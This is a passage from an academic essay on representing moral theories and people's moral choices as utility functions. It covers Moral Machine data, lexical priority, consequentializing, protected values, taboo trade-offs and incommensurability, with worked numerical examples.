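reproduces the consent table. It has no separate term for consent, so a reader who looked for one would think that consent did not matter. The other weights are easy to misread as well. If we use c = 1 to record that people agreed, the same scores come from U = 10 − 10h + 6hc, and the weight on harm has changed from −4 to −10. Both are correct, because the first is the effect of a shock with consent and the second is its effect without.

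The number of possible interaction terms also grows quickly with the number of features. The 18 features that Kim and colleagues used for self-driving cars have 153 possible pairs and 816 possible groups of three. Eight answers per person were already too few to estimate each person's 18 weights without also using the group's answers.

The remaining option is to let the context change a weight according to a rule. For example, lack of consent might lower an option's utility by six units multiplied by the severity of the harm, with a full shock counting as 1. A shock half as severe would then be three units worse without consent than with it. This is still an interaction algebraically, but one number covers every degree of harm, and the prediction about milder shocks can be tested. However, somebody has to work out the rule and specify which circumstances it covers. Readers also can't look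 up how much consent matters in a simple list of weights, because the answer depends on the harm.

### What a neural network found

In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths looked at how much people's judgments depart from a sum, using about 15 million Moral Machine choices between two groups of pedestrians. They started with a weighted sum that had 22 weights. Twenty were for the characters, one was a penalty if saving a group required the car to swerve, and one was a penalty if the group's members were crossing illegally. They also trained a neural network on the same choices, without specifying how the features combine.

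To improve the sum, the researchers compared it with the network's predictions rather than directly with the data, because the biggest differences from a large data set are often flukes. In one dilemma, for example, more than 99% of 649 respondents let the car kill four people rather than a dog and three cats, but in 44 similar dilemmas only 11% to 26% did so. The network's predictions smooth out such oddities. Where the sum and the predictions disagreed most, the researchers looked for a pattern and added terms to the sum to capture it. They repeated this four times.

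| Model | Choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Characters only | 71.9% |
| Characters and the two penalties | 75.6% |
| First round: six contrasts between groups | 76.0% |
| Second round: further contrasts | 76.4% |
| Third round: two-way combinations | 76.4% |
| Fourth round: three-way combinations | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Majority answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The six contrasts were humans against animals, old against young, more against fewer, male against female, fat against fit, and high against low status. The second round added others, such as pregnant women or doctors against other people. The last two rounds combined the contrasts with whether people were crossing legally and whether the car was heading for them. (The 80.4% is a generous ceiling, because it comes from the same answers it is meant to predict.)

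The total gain over the sum with two penalties was only 1.2 percentage points, so adding up separate contributions works well for most of these dilemmas. But matching the network took many more terms, and the final model is still a weighted sum only because the researchers redescribed its inputs. Its 211 weights are also much harder to interpret than the original 22. For example, a separate weight of 1.034 applies when the choice is between humans and animals, so the similar weights for a man (0.339) and a dog (0.333) don't mean that people value them almost equally.

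Adding every possible pair and trio of features to the model would not have been enough either. A model that started with 1,562 such terms and used a statistical procedure to discard the unimportant ones predicted only 75.8% of choices. A contrast such as humans against animals depends on everyone in both groups, so it amounts to an interaction between at least twenty features.

Agrawal and colleagues recruited 2,086 people for new experiments that tested three of the patterns. One was that people favor humans over animals less strongly when the human is a criminal. When the alternative was a dog, the share of participants who saved a criminal was 9 to 24 percentage points lower than the share who saved another person, depending on the dilemma.

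Another pattern directly violates independence. In the Moral Machine data, 64% of respondents saved a boy crossing illegally in the car's path rather than an old man. When an adult man was added to each side, only 52% saved the boy's side. In the researchers' initial model, adding the same person to both sides should make no difference. They suggest that people excuse children who cross illegally, but not a group that includes an adult.

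Counting the penalty for each person, as Kim and colleagues do, would explain this drop, since the adult with the boy is also crossing illegally. But it would also predict that the share who saved the boy would rise from 88% to about 92% when the boy's side crosses legally and the old man's side doesn't, and the share stayed at 88%.

The new experiment gave less clear support. Three of the four differences the researchers predicted were statistically significant, but so was one of the eight they did not expect. The supplementary table also shows the differences running in the opposite direction, with more people saving the child when an adult was present. This may be a labelling error, but the table as printed does not confirm the original pattern.

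The third pattern appeared at crossings without a signal, where nobody can tell who is at fault. When the car was heading for a woman and the alternative was a man, 51% of Moral Machine respondents saved her, close to the 50% average for legal and illegal crossings. When the positions were reversed, only 19% saved the man, compared with an average of 39%. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt to those they already want to save. The same asymmetry appeared in the new experiment, both between men and women and between athletes and large people.

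Additive models also did slightly better than neural networks in the later kidney studies by Cousins and colleagues, but those studies were small, and a network needs a lot of data to find interactions. In the Moral Machine data, additive models also did better than the network until the samples became large.

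## Which moral theories can be written as a utility function?

A moral theory may forbid some acts no matter how much good they would do, or permit people to do less than the best. It isn't obvious that a utility function, which assigns one number to each option, can represent either feature.

### Priorities that nothing can outweigh

In an ordering with lexical priority, no amount of a lower principle outweighs any amount of a higher one. The name comes from dictionaries, which sort words by their second letter only when the first letters are the same. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, uses the example of a choice between killing an innocent person and giving other people mild headaches. Some would say that we must choose the headaches, however many people get one.

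Suppose someone ranks outcomes by how long people spend in agony, and considers time in mild discomfort only to break ties. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no utility function can represent this kind of ordering over two continuous quantities. For any given length of agony, an outcome with no discomfort is better than one with an hour of discomfort, so their utilities must have a gap between them. The gaps for different lengths of agony cannot overlap, because every outcome with less agony ranks above every outcome with more. Each gap contains a fraction, so each length of agony would need its own fraction. But there are more possible lengths than fractions, because a numbered list can include every fraction but not every length.

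Her ranking is complete and transitive. Those two conditions guarantee that a utility function can represent a ranking of finitely many options, but Debreu's example shows that they do not guarantee this when the options form a continuum.

The problem disappears if the higher principle comes in whole units, as violations of rights do. Suppose that no choice ever puts more than 1,000 lives at stake. The function

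U = −1,001v − d

where v is the number of violations and d the number of deaths, then ranks outcomes exactly as lexical priority would. One violation costs 1,001 units, and preventing deaths can never gain more than 1,000. An observer who saw only such choices could not tell whether the person would ever trade a right for lives. If 1,002 lives were at stake, however, the function would favour the violation.

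In a random utility model, the weight imitates the right poorly when the number of lives at stake is near the limit. With b = 1 and 1,000 lives at stake, the two options differ by only one unit of utility, so the logistic formula gives a 27% probability that she violates the right. Raising the weight to 1,010 reduces this probability to below 0.01%.

A function can even imitate lexical priority when there is no limit on the number of lives. If n is the number of lives saved, we can use

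U = −v + n/(n + 1)

The fraction rises with every life saved but never reaches 1, so it never makes up for a violation. But each life adds less than the one before, and the tenth adds only a fifty-fifth as much as the first. Smith objects that this approach gives some people's wellbeing more weight than others'. It also produces strange results for gambles. Saving one person for certain has a utility of 0.5, while an even chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected utility of 0.4995, so the function ranks saving the one person higher.

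### Absolute prohibitions under risk

People usually know only that an act might break a moral rule. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers what a believer in absolute prohibitions could say about such acts. She could forbid every act that has any chance of breaking the rule. A rule against punishing the innocent would then close the criminal courts, because no verdict is beyond all possible doubt. She could forbid only acts that are certain to break the rule, but then the rule would almost never apply. Or she could forbid acts whose chance of breaking the rule exceeds some threshold.

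An infinite penalty on an outcome is one way to forbid any risk of it, but it can't rank larger and smaller risks. Smith imagines a doctor choosing between three medicines that all cure a fatal disease but have a 0.2, a 0.01 and a 0.00000001 probability of killing the patient. The doctor should obviously give the safest, but all three have an expected utility of minus infinity, because infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity.

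Infinite penalties also conflict with continuity, one of the conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Continuity implies that if good health is better than a headache and a headache is better than death, some gamble between good health and death is exactly as good as the headache. Someone who gives life lexical priority denies this because they consider any gamble that risks death worse than the headache, however small the risk.

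A pair of numbers works better than infinity. The first number is an act's expected number of violations, and the second is the value of its other effects, which we compare only if the first numbers are equal. This method picks the safest medicine. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that it also requires us to minimise the probability of a violation, whatever else we give up. If staying at home carries a slightly lower risk of killing a pedestrian, we must not drive a friend to the airport. Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2018) defends lexical priority by combining paired numbers with a rule for ignoring very small probabilities. Smith follows this approach, but judges which risks we may ignore by how abnormal an outcome would be instead of how improbable it is.

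*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) raises a different problem for thresholds. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop a skier is to shoot him. Shooting him is right if he means to kill, and absolutely forbidden if he is innocent. Suppose each has an 8% chance of being innocent, independently of the other, and the threshold is 10%. Shooting each skier, considered alone, is permitted. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%, so shooting both is forbidden.

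The reply that each shot needs its own assessment would have an odd result, because it would allow killing both skiers with two bullets but forbid a good enough marksman from killing both with one.

David Enoch and two colleagues proposed applying the threshold to each potential victim separately. Each skier faces only an 8% risk of wrongful death, so the rule would permit shooting both, with any number of bullets. Huemer objects that this rule favors spreading risk over many people over concentrating it on one. With a 10% threshold, we could expose 1,000 innocent people to a 9% risk of death each, which would kill about 90 of them, but we could not expose one person to an 11% risk. The original problem also returns when one person faces several separate risks.

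Ordinary finite utilities avoid some of these difficulties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which killing an innocent person has a utility of −1,000, while the utility of saving lives levels off below 100. It is then always wrong to do something certain to kill an innocent person, however many lives it saves, but acceptable to take a nearly 10% risk of killing one if that saves enough people.

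To apply this to the skiers, suppose saving ten people is worth 60, saving twenty is worth 84, each skier has a 5% chance of being innocent, and the death of a guilty skier counts for nothing. Shooting one skier has an expected utility of 60 − 50 = 10. Shooting both has an expected utility of 84 − 100 = −16, whether it takes one bullet or two. The advice is at least consistent, because once we have decided to shoot one skier, shooting the other adds only 24 and subtracts 50. But the second group of ten now counts for less than half as much as the first, only because other people on the mountain are already safe.

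Some moral views don't fit even this approach. In expected utility theory, the utility of an outcome cannot depend on how probable it was. Someone may think that a driver who races through a village and luckily hits nobody has still wronged the villagers, and that his drive was therefore worse than a safe one with the same result. We could make the recklessness part of the outcome, but the outcome would then include the chances of things that never happened.

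Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010), in *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions*, conclude that standard decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of the main rivals to consequentialism, though some variants fit less easily. They therefore think that decision theory is not exclusively consequentialist, but may not be neutral between moral theories. As the skier example suggests, a rule against killing that gives way at some level of risk can have a finite weight, whereas a rule that never gives way requires either a change to decision theory or a curve that makes some lives count for less.

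### Rewriting a theory as a ranking of outcomes

Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. To consequentialize another theory is to find a ranking of outcomes that makes consequentialism give the same verdicts. The philosopher James Dreier described the basic method in 1993. We count whatever features of acts the theory treats as relevant as part of the consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad outcome, as it did when we gave keeping one's word 50 units in Ross's case. An outcome must therefore include the act itself as well as its effects.

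Dreier wanted to defend commonsense morality against a charge of paradox. People who reject consequentialism seem to say that we must sometimes do less good than we could, but they no longer need to say this if we can rewrite their view as a ranking. He later argued that every plausible theory has a consequentialist counterpart and that the two are the same theory in different notation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* compares this to giving the boiling point of water as 100 degrees Celsius or 212 degrees Fahrenheit.

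Douglas Portmore thinks consequentialism is right that what we ought to do depends on which outcome we have most reason to prefer. Every intentional act aims at making the world go a certain way, so it seems natural that our reasons for acting should come from our reasons for wanting the world to go that way. Utilitarians add that we should always prefer the outcome with the most total welfare. Portmore rejects this, so he can agree with common sense about promises and killing.

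### Killing one to prevent two killings

Many people think it is wrong to kill an innocent person even to prevent two other killings. Suppose that Bert will kill two people unless Ann kills one. If every killing counts as −1, the utility is −1 if Ann kills and −2 if she doesn't, so she maximizes utility by killing. Counting each killing as −1,000 gives the same result, because two killings still have a lower utility than one.

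Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, shows that no single ranking of outcomes can represent the rule against killing. Suppose that in one possible world Ann kills somebody and Bert kills nobody, while in another Bert kills somebody and Ann kills nobody. If Ann has to choose between these worlds, the rule requires her to choose the one in which Bert kills. If Bert has to choose, it requires him to choose the one in which Ann kills. A single ranking would therefore have to put each world above the other.

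The solution is to give each person a separate ranking. For a person i, let

U(i) = −100 × (killings by i) − (killings by others)

| Ranking | Ann kills one | Bert kills two |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −1 | −2 |
| Ann's | −100 | −2 |
| Bert's | −1 | −200 |

Ann should not kill, and neither should Bert. They use the same formula, but it gives them different aims.

Sometimes the ranking must also depend on the time. Suppose Ann planted a bomb yesterday that will kill two people, and she can reach it only by killing a guard. Her own ranking gives −100 to killing the guard and −200 to letting the bomb go off, since she is responsible for all three deaths. If we think she still may not kill the guard, the large penalty must apply only to killings she commits now. Killing him then scores −100 and the explosion scores −2. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (Schroeder 2017) describes the project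 as letting value vary with both the agent and the time.

Models of how people choose already allow each person to have a different utility function. A woman who favours her sister maximises a function that gives the sister extra weight, while a stranger's function gives the sister no extra weight.

Brown doubts, however, that theories with relative rankings still tell everyone to maximise one thing, the good. Adding 1,000 to every utility in Bert's ranking would change no verdict about Ann or Bert, because nobody has to choose between an outcome as Ann ranks it and an outcome as Bert ranks it. Many combined rankings therefore fit the theory equally well, but Brown's definition of consequentialism requires exactly one. This is a good objection to calling such theories consequentialist, but it matters less to a modeller, who needs only a function for each person.

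### Good enough, and better than required

Brown proves that a theory fits a single complete ranking if and only if it meets three conditions. It must give everyone who faces the same options the same verdicts, which a rule against killing does not. It must always leave at least one permissible option, which rules out genuine dilemmas. (The philosopher Martin Peterson has suggested representing dilemmas by a cycle in which every option ranks below some other, but numbers cannot form a cycle.)

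Brown's remaining condition, dominance, requires that if one option is right and another is wrong in some choice, the wrong one is not right in any other choice where the first is available.

Satisficing theories, which require only results that are good enough, violate dominance. One such theory permits any option that produces at least 80% as much welfare as every alternative.

| Welfare of the options | Minimum required | Permissible | Wrong |
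|---|---|---|---|
| 120, 100, 80 | 96 | 120, 100 | 80 |
| 100, 80, 60 | 80 | 100, 80 | 60 |

The option with 80 units is wrong in the first row but permissible in the second, while the option with 100 is permissible in both. If permissible options are those with the highest utility, 100 must have higher utility than 80 in the first row and the same utility in the second. The first row is already a problem by itself, because 120 and 100 would have to tie there although 120 is plainly better.

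Acts beyond the call of duty raise the same difficulty. Say a man may keep both his kidneys or give one to a stranger, and giving is morally better. If giving has the higher utility, keeping is wrong, but if the two options tie, giving is no better. Any small benefit would also break the tie. If keeping both kidneys gained him five pounds, keeping would have slightly higher utility and donating would be forbidden.

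One remedy is to use two rankings and forbid an act only if some alternative ranks higher on both. Portmore describes such a theory, in which one ranking counts everyone's welfare but multiplies the agent's own by ten, and the other counts only the welfare of others. Suppose you have two painkillers and need both to relieve your pain, while each of two strangers needs only one. Relieving anyone's pain is worth one unit of welfare.

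| Option | Total, with your welfare counted ten times | Others' welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Take both tablets | 10 | 0 |
| Give one to each stranger | 2 | 2 |
| Give one away and waste the other | 1 | 1 |

You may take the tablets or give both away, because neither option scores higher in both columns. Wasting one is wrong because giving both away scores higher in both. If you had enough tablets to help eleven strangers, giving them away would score 11 in both columns, and keeping them for yourself would also be wrong. The multiplier of ten is arbitrary, but the structure allows some generous acts to be optional.

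A single utility function can still predict what the man with two kidneys will do, but not whether he thought he had to do it. Someone who donates from duty and someone who regards the donation as a gift may have identical weights, just as a measure of what John would do for his cousin did not show how much credit he deserved.

### Which properties matter, and how

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, propose a more general form that represents a moral theory by a list of the properties that matter in each context and a ranking of sets of those properties. They write N(x, K) for the set of relevant properties that option x has in context K. Option x is permissible if N(x, K) ranks at least as high as N(y, K) for every available option y.

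Dietrich and List illustrate the advantage with the economist Amartya Sen's example of a polite guest who never takes the biggest piece of cake. Offered a big, a medium and a small piece, she may take the medium or the small one. Offered only the medium and the small, she must take the small one. A utility function for pieces of cake can't represent this, because the medium piece would have to tie with the small one in the first case and rank below it in the second. Dietrich and List need only one property, being the biggest piece on offer, and a ranking that puts pieces without that property above pieces with it. The medium piece has the property only in the second case. Satisficing works in the same way, with the property of producing at least 80% as much welfare as every alternative.

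Dietrich and List's form can also express the rule against killing. In their version of an example by Bernard Williams, an army captain will kill ten innocent people unless a visitor called Jim kills one of them. If only the number of deaths matters, Jim should kill the one. Dietrich and List add a further property, which an option has if the person choosing it would kill someone, and they rank every option with this property below every option without it. Jim must then refuse. If the captain is choosing, killing the ten has this property, so he must not do it either.

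The ranking of properties need not be a sum of weights. It may leave some sets of properties incomparable, so it can represent dilemmas, and it doesn't have to be transitive. This generality makes it harder to learn a theory from choices, because the form rules out very little.

Dietrich and List also show that different theories can agree about every act. In one version of egoism, for example, Ann's welfare matters when Ann chooses, and Bert's matters when Bert does. In another, the chooser's welfare matters, whoever is choosing. Both versions recommend the same acts, but what matters changes from person to person only in the first. Verdicts alone therefore don't determine a theory, much as observations alone may not determine which scientific theory is true.

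### Can a form that fits everything explain anything?

Brown argues that not every moral theory can be written as a utility function if the descriptions of the options stay fixed. If every theory could be, the fact that one of them fits would seem uninformative. In the cake example, three pieces give four possible menus of two or more pieces. There are 189 ways to say which pieces are permissible on each menu, if at least one always is. A ranking of the three pieces, with ties allowed, can produce only 13 of them.

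The restriction no longer applies if we may redescribe the options. "The medium piece when a bigger one is available" and "the medium piece when it is the biggest" could count as different options with different utilities. Each piece then becomes a new option on every menu, and we can reproduce all 189 patterns by giving permissible options a utility of 1 and the others 0. Dietrich and List call such a representation uninformative because it only restates the theory's verdicts. Their own form would also fit any pattern if "being this option in this context" could be a relevant property, so they suggest restricting which properties are admissible.

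As with weights that vary by situation, the form makes a testable claim only if the modeller fixes the features in advance.

Even a utility function that matches a moral theory's verdicts may leave out why an act is wrong. According to Ross, if a broken promise is bad, it is bad only because breaking it is wrong. The consequentialist counterpart instead derives the wrongness from the badness. Christopher Howard makes a related complaint about the rule against killing. The natural reason not to kill one person to save five concerns the value of the person who would die, but a ranking that penalises only Ann's own killings makes her seem concerned with not being a killer rather than with the victim. Portmore replies that respect for the victim can itself give Ann reason to prefer the outcome in which she doesn't kill. That reply seems sound, but the explanation then comes from the principle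 of respect, which a Kantian already had, and the utility function only represents the resulting preference.

We can also translate moral theories into forms other than consequentialism. Kantians hold that right acts show proper respect for humanity. If we assume that an act does so exactly when it maximises welfare, we get a Kantian theory with the same verdicts as utilitarianism. A believer could likewise reach those verdicts by saying that God wills us to maximise welfare. Because translation works in several directions, the fact that a theory can be written as a utility function does not show that it was about maximising anything. Any explanation the function gives of moral choice has to come from its particular principles and weights, and from evidence that people use them.

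### Principles about a whole pattern of decisions

Some principles fit a utility function only if it assigns numbers to whole rules and not to single choices. Flanigan and Si define a decision rule as a complete plan that says what to do in every case. The respondent who wanted self-driving cars to spare men and women equally often has a view about such rules. Suppose there will be just two accidents, each involving one man and one woman. We can write her view as a utility for each of the four possible rules:

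| | Spare the man in accident 2 | Spare the woman in accident 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Spare the man in accident 1** | 0 | 1 |
| **Spare the woman in accident 1** | 1 | 0 |

This is a valid utility function, but it doesn't determine whom to spare in accident 1, because sparing the man there is better if the car will spare the woman in accident 2 and worse if it won't.

Flanigan and Si show that standard random utility models, including the logistic formula, assume that what a person wants in one case never depends on what happens in the others. Proportionality, which forbids a rule from harming protected groups disproportionately, violates this assumption, as do some forms of equal treatment. A model that treats cases separately fails to capture the strongest principles of this kind and can misrepresent the weaker ones.

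For example, the respondent might believe that cars already spare women too often, so she spares the man in every dilemma to restore the balance. A model fitted to her answers would give men a higher weight and recommend a rule that always spares them. That rule has a utility of 0, the lowest in her table. More answers of the same kind would only increase the statistical confidence in that higher weight.

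Asking people to compare whole rules would avoid this, but the number of rules grows very fast with the number of dilemmas. Twenty dilemmas with two options each allow more than a million rules. Flanigan and Si instead suggest asking people to state their priorities directly, in text or in answer to structured questions, and then using those priorities to interpret their choices. If the respondent had said that she wanted men and women spared equally often, there would have been no reason to interpret her answers as a preference for men.

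## What if people refuse to trade one principle for another?

A respondent who wants cars to spare men and women equally often at least knows what she wants. Other people may not think that either option is better, or may object to being made to choose. Suppose we ask the woman on many occasions whether her money should go to her sister or to the charity, and she picks each about half the time. Her answers could mean at least four things:

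- She is indifferent. Either gift would do as well as the other.
- It is a close call. One gift is slightly better, but she can't easily tell which.
- She thinks the gifts are incomparable. Neither is better, and they aren't equally good either.
- She refuses to compare them. She thinks a good sister doesn't weigh her family against strangers, and she answers only because the form won't let her continue otherwise.

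We could separate these cases by asking what would help her choose. If she is indifferent, a small bonus on one side should be enough. If it is a close call, more information or more time should help. Neither should help much if she thinks the gifts are incomparable, and if she refuses to compare them, she may find the bonus insulting.

Refusing a trade doesn't always lead to an even split. Someone who gives life lexical priority over money will choose the life every time.

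### Values that people say they would never trade

Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, studied values that people say they would not give up for any benefit, particularly an economic one. They proposed that these protected values come from rules about which actions are allowed, rather than from concern about outcomes. If so, people should think a small violation is as bad as a large one, and they should feel bound by the rule even when breaking it changes nothing. People who hold forests as a protected value tend to say that they shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if their purchase would have no effect on the company. Lim and Baron found the same properties in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States.

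Taken literally, a protected value has infinite utility, and Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues doubt that this idea is coherent. It also causes trouble in surveys, because a single respondent who puts an infinite price on a forest makes the average price infinite, whatever everyone else says. Baron and Leshner (2000) therefore ran seven experiments, reported in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, to find out whether people mean it when they say they would never trade such a value.

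In one study, an interviewer read 50 students 13 situations, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or dumping a factory's rubbish in a river. The students called 57% of them unacceptable however great the benefits. When the interviewer asked for benefits that might justify these actions, the students could think of some about half the time but withdrew only about 10% of their refusals.

A later experiment had a control group and found a clearer effect. Participants who had to look for counterexamples to half of the items protected 48% of those items before the exercise and 34% after it. The figures for the other items were 46% and 47%, so the exercise did not change participants' views of them. Most of the counterexamples traded something for more of the same thing, such as some lives for more lives or some species for more species. Many participants therefore seem to have been refusing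 to trade life for money, rather than putting it above every competing consideration.

In another experiment, which varied the odds, forty-nine people decided whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might, for instance, halve child malnutrition in the poorest countries but drive a wild plant to extinction. People counted as having a protected value if they said the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm, or unacceptable even then. The table shows how often people approved the wheat when the benefit was certain.

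| Chance of the harm | No protected value | Protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

People with protected values were much more reluctant, but they responded to the odds like everyone else. They might have been treating very small chances as zero, which would be compatible with an absolute rule, so the last experiment also varied the amount of harm, from one occurrence to 125. Under an absolute rule, the amount should not matter, but it affected approval about as much for protected values as for others.

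Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". That description fits the wheat decisions better than the interviews, where people maintained nine in ten of their refusals. A safer claim is that people who express an infinite value often behave as if it were large and finite, at least on questionnaires about imaginary policies.

### The offence of comparing

People may object to weighing two things even if they would have no trouble choosing between them. Fiske and Tetlock point out in *Taboo Trade-offs* that asking people what their children are worth in money is offensive as well as confusing. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) tested reactions to such exchanges. They call an exchange taboo if it sets something sacred, such as a life, against something secular, such as money, and tragic if both sides are sacred.

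In their first experiment, 90 student activists, classified as libertarians, conservatives, liberals or socialists, judged five routine purchases, such as food or a house, and nine taboo ones, including votes, body organs and the right to adopt an orphan. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 2.68 for routine purchases and 4.48 for taboo ones. Libertarians hardly minded the taboo purchases, while socialists disliked even some of the routine ones, so what counts as taboo depends a good deal on a person's politics.

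In the second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, who runs a hospital. In the taboo version, he can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny or on things like equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, he has one liver for two dying boys. Robert decides either quickly and easily or after long, difficult thought. The table shows readers' average outrage, again on a scale from 1 to 7.

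| Robert's choice | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo: saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Taboo: spends the money on the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Tragic: saves Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Tragic: saves the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |

When Robert saved Johnny instead of spending the money on the hospital, readers thought worse of him if he had hesitated. When he had to choose between two boys, they thought better of him for hesitating. Readers of the taboo version were also more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign, which Tetlock and colleagues interpret as an attempt to cleanse themselves of a contaminating thought. (The story may also have persuaded them that hospitals need more organs.)

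Tetlock and colleagues argue that readers are outraged because merely comparing a sacred value with money damages it. But readers might have been estimating Robert's weights. People take longer to choose when two options have similar utilities, so a long delay suggests that he found a child's life and new equipment about equally valuable. When the choice is between two boys, the same delay suggests that both lives mattered to him. Readers would then be angry about the exchange rate they infer, which a utility model can represent. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could tell readers that Robert calculated carefully and concluded that Johnny's life was worth far more than any equipment. If readers were still angry, they would be objecting to the comparison itself.

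### Changing the words or the time allowed

According to *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003), people often go along with a taboo exchange once someone describes it as routine or tragic. Robert could say, for example, that the million dollars would save other patients. People's change of mind might show that their refusal was shallow, or that they object to trading lives for money and have now learned that lives are at stake on both sides.

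Studies disagree about whether wording affects people's willingness to trade one value for another. In *Protected values and omission bias* (1999), Ritov and Baron found that some people would sacrifice a value to prevent a loss but not to make a gain, although the same outcome can be described as either. Tanner and Medin found in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* that people with strong protected values gave the same answers to environmental problems whether the outcomes were described positively or negatively, while people with few protected values changed their answers considerably. On this evidence, people who refuse to trade are more consistent than those who are willing to.

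Nor do refusals seem to be snap judgments that disappear on reflection. Persson and Tinghög (2023), in *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs*, asked 1,501 people about transactions such as selling kidneys. For each scenario, half of the participants had to answer within 35 seconds, while the others had to wait at least that long. The researchers expected more repugnance under time pressure but found no difference. (Thirty-five seconds is not much time to reconsider a moral conviction, of course.)

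### Neither better nor equal

Philosophers who believe in incommensurability usually claim that some pairs of options have no ranking at all. This is stronger than claiming that some goods lack a common unit, because we can often rank things without one, as judges do at a dog show.

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that certain relationships depend on refusing to compare them with money. A man may take a job that keeps him away from his wife for a month, yet be indignant if a stranger offers him the same money to stay away from her. Raz thought such a man regards his wife's company and money as not comparable, rather than valuing her company more, and that people who don't see friendship this way are incapable of having friends. Tetlock and colleagues borrow Raz's idea but describe the sacred side as infinitely important, which would mean it outranks money, while Raz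 held that neither outranks the other.

The small-improvement argument doesn't depend on anyone being offended. Suppose the woman has thought hard about her sister and the charity and judges that neither gift is better. Somebody then offers to add £20 to the gift if it goes to her sister. The larger gift to her sister is clearly better than the original one. If the two original gifts were equally good, the larger one would also be better than the gift to the charity. But she doesn't think an extra £20 settles the matter. So the original gifts were not equally good, even though neither was better.

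Ruth Chang accepts this argument but denies that such options are incomparable. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and they don't seem exactly equal. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad painter, so a composer and a painter can be compared. A series of slightly better painters connects Talentlessi to Michelangelo, and Chang thinks that no such small improvement could make a painter incomparable with Mozart. Mozart and Michelangelo must therefore be comparable. Since neither is better and they are not equal, she concludes that there is a fourth way to compare things, which she calls being "on a par".

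One reply is that the woman doesn't know which gift is better. She may be unsure how much her sister would benefit, and if so, £20 is too little to remove her doubt. Chang answers that the same pattern appears where ignorance is less plausible, such as when someone has just tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and is deciding which tastes better to her.

Another reply is that "better" is vague, like "bald". John Broome defends this view in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997). Suppose the sister's gain rises in tiny steps until helping her is definitely better. If there is a zone of parity on the way, its upper edge is presumably vague. At that edge, it is false that the charity is better, but not false that helping the sister is better. Broome thinks this asymmetry makes helping the sister better, so the edge can't be vague after all. Parity would then need an implausibly sharp boundary,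 so he concludes that the whole zone is vague. Some philosophers reject his principle that such an asymmetry settles which option is better.

Chang also points out that we lose nothing by settling a borderline case of baldness by stipulation, but that settling a choice between a sister and strangers this way seems to leave the real question unanswered. A defender of vagueness can reply that we dislike arbitrary stipulations about anything important, so the discomfort may come from the stakes rather than from a fourth relation.

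The dispute makes less difference to a modeller than one might expect, because the same arithmetic suits all three views. Suppose everyone's welfare has a weight of 1, and the woman's extra weight on kinship is a range from 0.5 to 1.5 instead of a single number. If her sister gains 10 units, helping her scores between 15 and 25 and helping the charity scores 20, so neither option wins at every weight. The same is true if the sister gains 11 units, which gives a range of 16.5 to 27.5. Helping her wins at every weight only if she gains more than 13⅓ units.

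If the gifts are on a par, every weight in the range may be reasonable to have, roughly as Wlodek Rabinowicz proposes. If "better" is vague, each weight is an acceptable way of making it precise. If the woman is ignorant, one weight is correct and she doesn't know which. The small-improvement pattern follows in all three cases, and a single estimated weight leaves something out in each.

### What a fitted model does with conflict

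When two options have equal utilities, a standard random utility model gives each a probability of one half. The model therefore doesn't distinguish a woman who is torn between her sister and four strangers from one who doesn't care which of two identical tins of soup she gets.

Slightly improving one option can show that the formula doesn't fit a person's choices. Suppose someone chooses a larger gift to her sister over a smaller one 99 times in 100, and chooses the smaller gift and a gift to charity equally often. The logistic formula then implies that she should choose the larger gift over the charity 99 times in 100. If she still chooses the two about equally often, no pair of weights can make the formula fit.

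A modeller could still assign her utilities by supposing that she puts family first on some days and strangers first on others, and always prefers a larger gift to a smaller one. This would predict her choices well. But it also implies that she has a clear preference every day, when she may be torn every day, and we can't tell which is true from her choices alone.

Flanigan and Si propose keeping the evidence for each option separate. We multiply each principle's weight by how strongly it favours one option over the other, then add up the results in favour of each option. This gives two scores instead of one difference. If the two scores add up to less than a threshold, the person is indifferent, because the choice has little effect on anything she cares about. If the total is high enough but the difference between the scores is small relative to that total, she is in conflict. Otherwise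 she has a clear preference.

The table applies this to a woman who weights kinship and concern for everyone at 0.5 each. She is indifferent if the total is below 0.25, and in conflict if the difference is less than a quarter of the total. The last column gives the logistic formula's prediction with b = 10.

| Choice | Evidence for the first | Evidence for the second | State | Chance of choosing the first |
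|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her sister or four strangers | 0.40 | 0.38 | Conflict | 55% |
| One stranger or another who would gain slightly less | 0.02 | 0 | Indifference | 55% |
| Her sister or a stranger who would gain little | 0.40 | 0.10 | Clear preference | 95% |

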